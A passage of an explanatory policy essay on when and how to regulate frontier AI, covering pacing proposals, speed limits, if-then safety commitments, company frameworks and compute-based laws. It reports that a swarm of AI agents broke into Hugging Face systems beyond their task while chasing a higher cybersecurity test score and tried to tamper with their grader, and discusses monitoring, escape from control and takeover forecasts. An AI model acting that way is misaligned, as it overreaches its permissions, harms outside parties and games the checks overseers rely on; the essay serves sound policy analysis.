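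In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). One reason to involve the government is that a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares this to two prisoners who would both do better by cooperating but can't trust each other to do it.

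In his September essay, Amodei, who had signed the statement, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI's contribution to building AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems that nobody had asked them to touch. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is about the size of *L* in the worked example.

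The agents had already demonstrated that they would attack outsiders and try to tamper with the system that graded them, so his forecast projected only how much stronger such agents would become. This makes it better supported than the 2023 forecasts, though six to twelve months is a short and uncertain horizon.

Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying them for that purpose would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

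- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

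At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would include risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Under the speed limit, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The government could also block a company from training a model or using it internally if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

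As an experiment, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for its own models that could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested another kind of limit, in which companies would agree not to go beyond a certain pretraining loss until they could better understand and monitor their models.

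The speed limit is based on a projection, even though a new model's measured abilities would trigger it. It is meant to prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement, which Amodei says AI can't do yet. A government that waited for a demonstration would adopt the rule only after the event it is meant to prevent.

### Calls to prohibit superintelligence

Other people want to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the work. Early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for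 AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 71,000 people have signed.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would go further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it had little chance of passing.

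The researcher Paul Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

Under the formula, a pause needs a much larger *L* than a testing rule does. If a pause costs $100 billion and *e* and *r* stay at 0.5 and 0.3, it would break even against a $500 billion loss only if the danger were certain, and against a $50 trillion loss if the probability were 1%. The case for a pause therefore depends on losses from a global catastrophe or extinction, the events whose probability is hardest to estimate.

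Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development. He thinks it is infeasible, would deprive society of AI's benefits, and would risk letting authoritarian states build the technology first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Whether the probabilities are good enough

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They see three ways to justify a probability, and think that each fails here:

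- A forecaster can count similar events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened.
- A forecaster can calculate from a well-understood theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for AI.
- A forecaster can use personal judgement, but then the estimates vary enormously.

For the third point they cite a 2022 tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Forecasters with a strong record on other questions had a median of 0.38%. These figures are for extinction, not a $500 billion loss, but disagreement this wide about the loss would make the formula useless for the example, because both break-even points, 2% and 8%, fall inside the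 experts' range.

A forecaster's track record can't settle who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is identical except that he never gives a figure below 1%, and so overstates every rarer danger. Telling the two apart with confidence would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and around a trillion under another.

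Some critics of this approach object on political grounds that a government owes people reasons they can examine when it limits their freedom, and a guess doesn't provide any. They worry that even a tiny probability, multiplied by an enormous loss, can seem to justify any policy. They oppose restrictions on AI development and favor measures that would help even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

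Hickman (2024) replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote that restricting development was likely to increase the risk, and she asked by how much. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, gave the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Metaculus's forecasters put the chance at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still saying it would not happen.

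The example is weaker than it looks, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for geopolitical events. Her point about vague forecasts is better. Refusing to act early also relies on believing either that *p* is low or that late action will work well enough, and the evidence for those beliefs is no firmer. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that whoever wants to restrict others bears the burden of proof, which is a principle about government that better forecasts would not settle.

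Their objection applies most strongly to a ban and less to rules about hacking or automated research, where they accept that forecasts of specific milestones can be useful and that people can check forecasters' records. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI with electricity and the internet. Narayanan, a leading critic of risk forecasts, still doubted in September 2026 that AI was close to superintelligence or to an explosive speed-up. But he also wrote that fully automated self-improvement, which no AI system has achieved, was a more important and more tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence, because people would no longer be involved at enough points to stay in control.

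### Targets that nobody can define, and rules for the wrong risk

A rule about a future ability has to describe that ability before it exists. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a ban on self-improvement would cover a coding agent that cleans up a company's training software, or one that runs experiments and picks the best result. Without a clear definition, he isn't sure what the ban would prohibit.

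The Sanders bill has a similar problem. It defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Today's models already outperform nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics and do worse than ordinary people at other tasks, so the first half of the definition could cover existing models, or it could cover no model for years. The second half describes an ability that nobody could safely demonstrate in full.

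Amodei accepts that self-improvement ranges from routine programming to a model that builds its successor alone. His waiting period would keep the newest model from all such work for a fixed time, so regulators would not have to find the exact point where it becomes dangerous. They would still have to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable, and a company could release many small improvements to avoid the wait. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new AI rules, thinks short delays for safety testing are a reasonable compromise. He is less convinced by proposals for three to nine months of public use first, because ordinary use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a laboratory's research tools.

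Lawmakers can also choose the wrong target, even if they define it clearly, which lowers *e* in the formula. If the early rule in the example averted only 35% of the loss, the break-even probability would be 8% even with slow officials. If it averted less than 30%, early action would not be worthwhile at any probability.

The 2023 proposals emphasized testing models for dangerous abilities before release, but according to Axios, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. A law that required more of these tests without requiring companies to contain them could have increased the danger. Anderljung and colleagues did list both hacking and escape from human control among the abilities to watch for, and they wanted standards that regulators could revise quickly. They predicted the danger better than they predicted when it would arise. Lorica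 considers rules for securing the training environment the least controversial of the current proposals, and the Hugging Face attack now supports them.

### Who benefits from early rules

Companies that already do what a rule requires have little to lose from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but argues that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic, which would have the government impose Anthropic's testing practices on everyone else. He also doubts that embedded evaluators would be independent. Bank supervisors have power because the law puts them in banks, whereas an evaluator paid a fifth as much as company staff will probably apply for a job at the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron.

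Amodei's November essay answers some of this. It proposes that the law require evaluators at every frontier company and let government block models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two further passages: federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and complying with it should not protect a company from being sued. These positions would be odd for a company that only wanted to regulate itself. But the practices are still ones Anthropic has begun, and the essay does not remove the worry about who pays the evaluators.

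Early action entrenches large companies more under some rules than others. Paperwork burdens small firms most, while a waiting period holds back whichever company has the strongest model and gives its rivals a chance to catch up. Companies are therefore reluctant to adopt a long waiting period on their own.

### How much time the proposals would buy

Some people who want early action think the current proposals are far too weak. The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group that Lifland belongs to, has estimated how long each measure would delay the milestones in its forecasts. By its estimate, Anthropic's six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay holds up one training run while the company's other research continues.

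The waiting periods do better because they would apply to each new model. A 14-day wait throughout a rapid take-off would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty around these medians is wide. The estimates also assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

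Häggström (2026) was harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver should stop. He had understood Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50, but after the November essay he revised that to 85.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" and reports that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. The estimate of two or three days excludes anything those staff achieve in the meantime. Lifland also sees value in practising a waiting period before anyone badly needs one.

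Still, by these estimates, none of the measures comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Even the legal wait would add less than half a year unless the agency lengthened it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement.

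## The case for writing the rule now and applying it when a capability is shown

Lawmakers can pass a law now that requires developers to protect a model in certain ways if it ever shows a certain ability. People who want to wait and people who want to act early both tend to assume that a duty starts when the law passes, but this one would start only when a model showed the ability. Lawmakers would use forecasts to choose which abilities the law names, and companies would use them to choose which safeguards to start building before they are required.

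The newsletter Transformer argued for this approach during the fight over SB 1047. Until a model shows the capability that triggers the restrictions, companies only have to make a plan and test their models regularly. People who think AI will never help an amateur make a biological weapon can accept such a rule because it will cost little, and people who expect it to happen next year can accept it because the restrictions would take effect then.

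The earlier break-even example shows the appeal of an if-then rule, which is written now and applied when a capability is shown. In that example, an early rule cost $2 billion and averted 50% of a $500 billion loss, while a late rule averted 30%. The early rule broke even with the late one at a 2% probability of the danger. Suppose an if-then rule costs $100 million for planning and testing, plus the full $2 billion if the danger appears, and averts 45% of the loss. It breaks even with the late rule at about 0.14%. Above roughly 7%, however, the early rule is the better choice, because averting the extra 5% of the loss is worth more than the money saved by waiting.

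### One rule, part by part

Karnofsky (2024) works through an example in detail in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. He helped develop the idea of such commitments in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial stake in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

His example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The rule assumes the model is helping someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model has this capability if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that causes a catastrophe.

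The ideal test would give one group of amateurs the model and another group only search engines and textbooks, then count the successes in each. Nobody can run it, because the participants would be making weapons. Researchers could use a harmless pathogen that is as hard to handle. They could also have a human expert play the model's part in a chat channel, to find out where amateurs need the most help. In 2024 they usually just asked the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to be a good adviser, but doing well doesn't guarantee that it would be.

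Easy tests therefore stop being useful as models improve. In his follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky suggests designing "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could run within about a year. The model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Passing would not prove the model is dangerous in the real world, but no harder practical test would be left, so he thinks the developer should assume it probably is dangerous.

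His rule sets the results that safeguards must achieve and lets the developer choose the methods. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A red team can test the first requirement by trying to get the advice.

The safeguards must be in place by the time the model acquires the ability. A developer without them is not allowed to release the model or even store it, so in practice the developer has to stop training when it sees warning signs. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer that requires the safeguards once tests suggest the ability is near.

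Forecasts come in when someone has to choose the abilities. Karnofsky looks for those that might appear fairly soon, that would take difficult preparation to make safe, and that have a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. Fraud is an example of what this leaves out, because banks could improve their defences after the first incidents. He ends up with six candidates:

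- helping an amateur to make a chemical or biological weapon
- helping a state with moderate resources to make much worse ones
- making professional persuasion far more cost-effective
- greatly strengthening such a state's hacking operations
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws
- automating or greatly speeding up AI research

### Company frameworks and their margins

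The leading developers had already written safety frameworks in this form. Karnofsky compared three of them in September 2024.

| Company | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model scores "high" or "critical" in one of four risk categories | Release only if safeguards bring the score down to "medium"; stop development if it stays "critical" |
| Anthropic | A model reaches a stated capability level | Stricter security and protection against misuse, with a pause if they are not ready |
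| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | Safeguards that the company picks case by case, with a halt or extra precautions if they are not ready |

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, also aimed for warning tests that would go off at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The company would test again at least every time effective compute grew fourfold, so a model that had not set off the tests at one check could not become dangerous before the next.

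If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a sixfold margin would last about nine months. But a model might reach the warning level just after one check, and nobody would notice until the next. By then only a 1.5-fold margin would remain, and the company would have about two months to finish its safeguards.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates because it could not confidently predict how a model would perform with six times the compute. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also admits that some of its first year's tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step.

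### What happened near the thresholds

The clearest example of a commitment that held is from May 2025, when Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. These included classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with pushing it to build them and describes the cost as reasonable.

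That same month, however, Anthropic changed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that amateurs were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking the model than by using a stolen copy. This is plausible, but a company that can change the required safeguards just before a model triggers them has not bound itself very tightly.

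OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing "high risk" models with safeguards, after promising to release nothing above "medium". This change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the score after safeguards. More importantly, OpenAI might release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and left it to other policies, including its terms of use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to a model with Critical capabilities.

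On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned run on hold. It also began to monitor Astra whenever the model used tools. Its monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did reach the Critical level, the first of its models to do so.

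OpenAI acted before it was sure, and the delays hurt it considerably. But it was also building safeguards for a model that already existed. It had not previously monitored every training and testing run in which models used tools, and it tightened its controls after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds it had mostly drafted in 2023.

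Anthropic had made a larger change in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company had originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The new version of its policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

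Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model when the company has a clear lead or strong evidence that every close competitor is being careful. It makes no such promise when a careless rival is close behind, though it says it might pause anyway. It reasons that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones will set the pace. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

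### Amodei's argument of June 2026

Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* applies a similar sequence to the law. His doubts about the laws proposed in 2023 and 2024 come partly from Anthropic's experience. When a company writes a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, he says, the ones that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Revising such a list is much harder for a legislature than for a company.

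Anthropic first supported disclosure laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Amodei groups these with export controls on chips and better data on jobs as measures that kept options open. After Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security, he wanted binding tests modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's tests for certifying aircraft. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release, with protections against political favouritism.

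He wrote that the most powerful models might one day resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft, and that severe biological risks could be harder to manage than hacking because attackers have the advantage. But he didn't think "we should get ahead of ourselves". He thought governments should deal with the dangers now emerging and prepare to respond faster to the next ones.

This only partly fits the middle view. Mythos had demonstrated hacking ability, but Amodei's tests would also cover biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, where he was still forecasting. The hacking demonstration had made him willing to act on projections in those areas, at least by requiring tests.

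No one had written a trigger in advance either, so Mythos led to a campaign for a new law, and Amodei feared that the early government actions were at least a year behind the technology. His restraint was also short-lived. Within three months, after the attack on Hugging Face, he called for a slowdown, and by November he called for the speed limit, which guards against an ability that nobody has demonstrated.

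Amodei would also use advance rules to remove regulatory requirements. New drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions in place of some animal toxicity tests, for example. They could then drop those tests as soon as the predictions were good enough.

### Laws that can change

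One way to make a statute easier to revise is to let an agency adjust the details. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold through a delegated act as algorithms and hardware improve. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which can be extended by another three. Congress can delegate power too, but it would have to do so explicitly, because American courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024.

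Scheduled reviews are weaker, because somebody still has to act on them. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 requires a report on the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. California's SB 53 has a state department recommend new definitions every year, but the legislature can ignore its recommendations. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, revising it about every four months. Some of those revisions weakened the policy, so a slower process also has advantages.

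A law can also be written to expire unless legislators renew it. This limits the damage from a bad early rule, but legislators may renew a law without much thought or let a useful one lapse. In 2001 Congress set sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire in 2005. It made fourteen of them permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed in 2020 after several extensions.

Under a 2022 law, the manufacturer of a medical device can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan for future changes. For software that uses AI, the FDA expects the plan to describe the changes, how the company will test them and what risks they bring. An update that stays within the plan needs no new application, but one that goes beyond it may need another review. For example, a company could get advance permission to use images from new scanners to retrain a program that reads brain scans,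 as long as its accuracy stays above a stated level.

A regulator could use the same method for frontier models, letting a developer keep updating an approved model while its scores on hacking tests stay below a limit. The comparison is imperfect because the FDA judges a device against its intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single use. The plan would instead have to set limits on dangerous abilities, which someone would have to be able to measure.

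### Who writes the trigger, and whether anyone can measure it

The newsletter Transformer describes three possible arrangements. Companies could make voluntary commitments, the government could require companies to write and keep commitments, or the government could write the commitments itself. Transformer preferred the second, which was also SB 1047's approach. It argued that companies under competitive pressure would break voluntary promises, and warned that lawmakers who began only after a model crossed a threshold might need another 24 months. But it also said that nobody yet knew enough to put particular triggers into law.

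The rewriting of company frameworks in 2025 and 2026 bears out the worry about voluntary promises. It also exposes a gap in laws that require a company to follow its own framework, because the company can weaken the framework first unless the law also requires a regulator to approve any weakening.

*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (2024) would leave it to experts at the national AI safety institutes to decide when AI is too close to escaping human control. One reader called the article clickbait because its headline promised a solution, yet the institutes would still have to work out the crucial details. Laws often delegate details to experts, but this works only if the experts can work them out.

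Anthropic's experience suggests that tests may not show clearly or soon enough whether a model is dangerous. By early 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

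Automated AI research has proved just as hard to define. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. If effective compute normally grew ninefold each year, a doubled rate would mean 81-fold growth. In July 2026 the company had to decide whether the threshold would be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. It decided that the threshold would not be met.

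Given this uncertainty, both companies have acted when they could not rule a capability out. This is safer than waiting for proof, but the duty no longer depends on a demonstration. Acting without proof also persuades fewer people. Anthropic found that it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act because of its own doubts.

If tests miss the danger half the time, the if-then rule in the break-even example averts 37.5% of the loss on average, and the early rule becomes the better choice at a probability of about 3% instead of 7%.

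### Safeguards and self-interest

Even a clear trigger does little good if the safeguards don't exist. In 2023 Anthropic left its higher safety levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later. It then found that some of the protections it had in mind might be impossible for one company to provide alone. It cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and probably dependent on help from national security agencies. A law that required such protection would effectively ban the model, and legislators would come under pressure to relax the requirement.

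Karnofsky warned in 2024 that if AI advanced quickly, the commitments might not be ready in time. He thought practices might be mature enough for formal standards, and then regulation, in about two years. Nearly two years later, OpenAI was still moving its research onto more secure systems, and a significant number of Astra projects were waiting for the move.

The companies that promote if-then rules also benefit from them, because the rules don't restrict current products until a test shows a problem, and the developer often designs and runs the test. However, OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's early use of ASL-3 burdened both companies, and no law required either step.

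Competition explains much of the backsliding, since OpenAI and Anthropic both made some of their promises depend on what rivals do. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei as saying in November that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company that defects could endanger the public. A national law would stop companies from using a domestic rival's corner-cutting as an excuse, though they could still point to foreign rivals. Karnofsky accepted escape clauses about rivals in early voluntary commitments, but he thought governments should eventually regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves.

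## What existing licensing and reporting rules act on

Few AI laws depend on whether a model has a dangerous ability. Most rules for frontier models apply once training compute reaches a set amount, and several also depend on the company's revenue. The main exception is a June 2026 US executive order, under which officials use a secret test of hacking ability but cannot require anyone to take it.

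| Rule | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | "High-impact capabilities", which officials presume above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, rescinded 2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government |
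| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report the worst incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Close to California's | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident |
| US Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Score on a classified test of hacking ability | None; developers may give the government early access |

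### The European Union

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This definition compares models with each other and includes no test of danger, so the strongest model on the market would qualify even if it were harmless.

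The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models with high-impact capabilities. Officials can establish these capabilities by testing a model, but they presume them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists, using criteria such as test results, the size of the model and the number of business users.

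Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it. The developer of Larch, the invented model that needs 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, knows from its budget that the model will meet the condition, so it would have to notify the Commission before training had got far. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, developers should estimate the total FLOP before the main training run starts. The developer may then argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing used to train it, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

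A Code of Practice from July 2025 uses forecasts more directly. Most leading developers signed it, though Meta refused. Under its safety chapter, a developer divides each serious risk into tiers, normally defined by capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It then estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached, and explains its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The developer has to plan for the next tier before a test shows that a model has reached it, but the estimate does not bring any safeguard into force.

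Under the AI Act, developers can release a model without a licence or other permission from the Commission. Since 2 August 2026, though, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). Under Article 93, it can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission starts from a forecast based on compute, but needs evidence about the particular model before it can make that demand.

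### American rules based on compute

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, covered "dual-use foundation models". These included models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, and models that could easily be modified to perform well at them. Because this definition depends on capability, nobody can apply it to a model that does not exist yet. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, companies therefore had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the model learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. They also had to report computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which at full speed would reach 10²⁶ in about twelve days. The next administration rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, its first day, before the department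 had finalized its reporting rules.

Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model for which it has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" with heavier duties.

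Capabilities matter at the next step, when a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which capability thresholds it uses, and what it does when a model crosses one. The company chooses the thresholds and can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If it breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

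The first public dispute under the law concerned one of these company thresholds. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. There might have been no dispute if OpenAI had set its "high" threshold slightly higher.

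SB 53 also contains a version of the marginal-risk test. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Information from a model does not count towards this risk if people could get much the same information from a source other than a foundation model. A company therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer on the grounds that a rival's model gives it too.

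New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs. It set a lower threshold of $5 million for models made by distillation, in which a new model is trained on a frontier model's answers. The lower threshold addressed a weakness of using compute as a proxy for capability, since distillation can transfer much of a model's ability at a small fraction of the original cost. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it close to California's SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 also follows California's approach, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

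Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma because the reports it requires can inform later laws. But California's Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first yearly summary of incidents until January 2027, and the summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or public safety.

California's Department of Technology must also start recommending updates to the law's definitions by then. It must prefer definitions that let developers tell before training whether the law will cover them, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can check. Capability tests do badly on the first criterion and often on the other two. The legislature has therefore steered the department towards measures like compute and revenue, regardless of what it learns about their accuracy.

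### A secret test of hacking ability

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order sets no compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether each model qualifies after consulting other officials.

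Developers can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. They can also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help to choose those partners. This is all voluntary, and under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy site, explains that to impose a licence, the president would have needed an existing statute, which the order does not cite, or a new one from Congress.

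The order comes closer than any of the compute laws to acting on a demonstrated capability, but it acts only on hacking, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking and excellent at designing pathogens. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps: a major developer might decline to take part, the agencies might draw the criteria too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

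Secrecy makes sense for a test that would otherwise show attackers what to look for, but it also keeps developers from knowing what triggers a review. According to the newsletter issue *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. Tech Policy Press suggests a compromise in which officials would keep the detailed tests classified but publish a simpler screen based on compute or capability and update it as models improve. Developers would at least know when to expect a review.

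The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. That month the government reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for the records, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government later declined to produce key documents. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that which models the framework covers also remains an open question.

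### Why some people call it licensing

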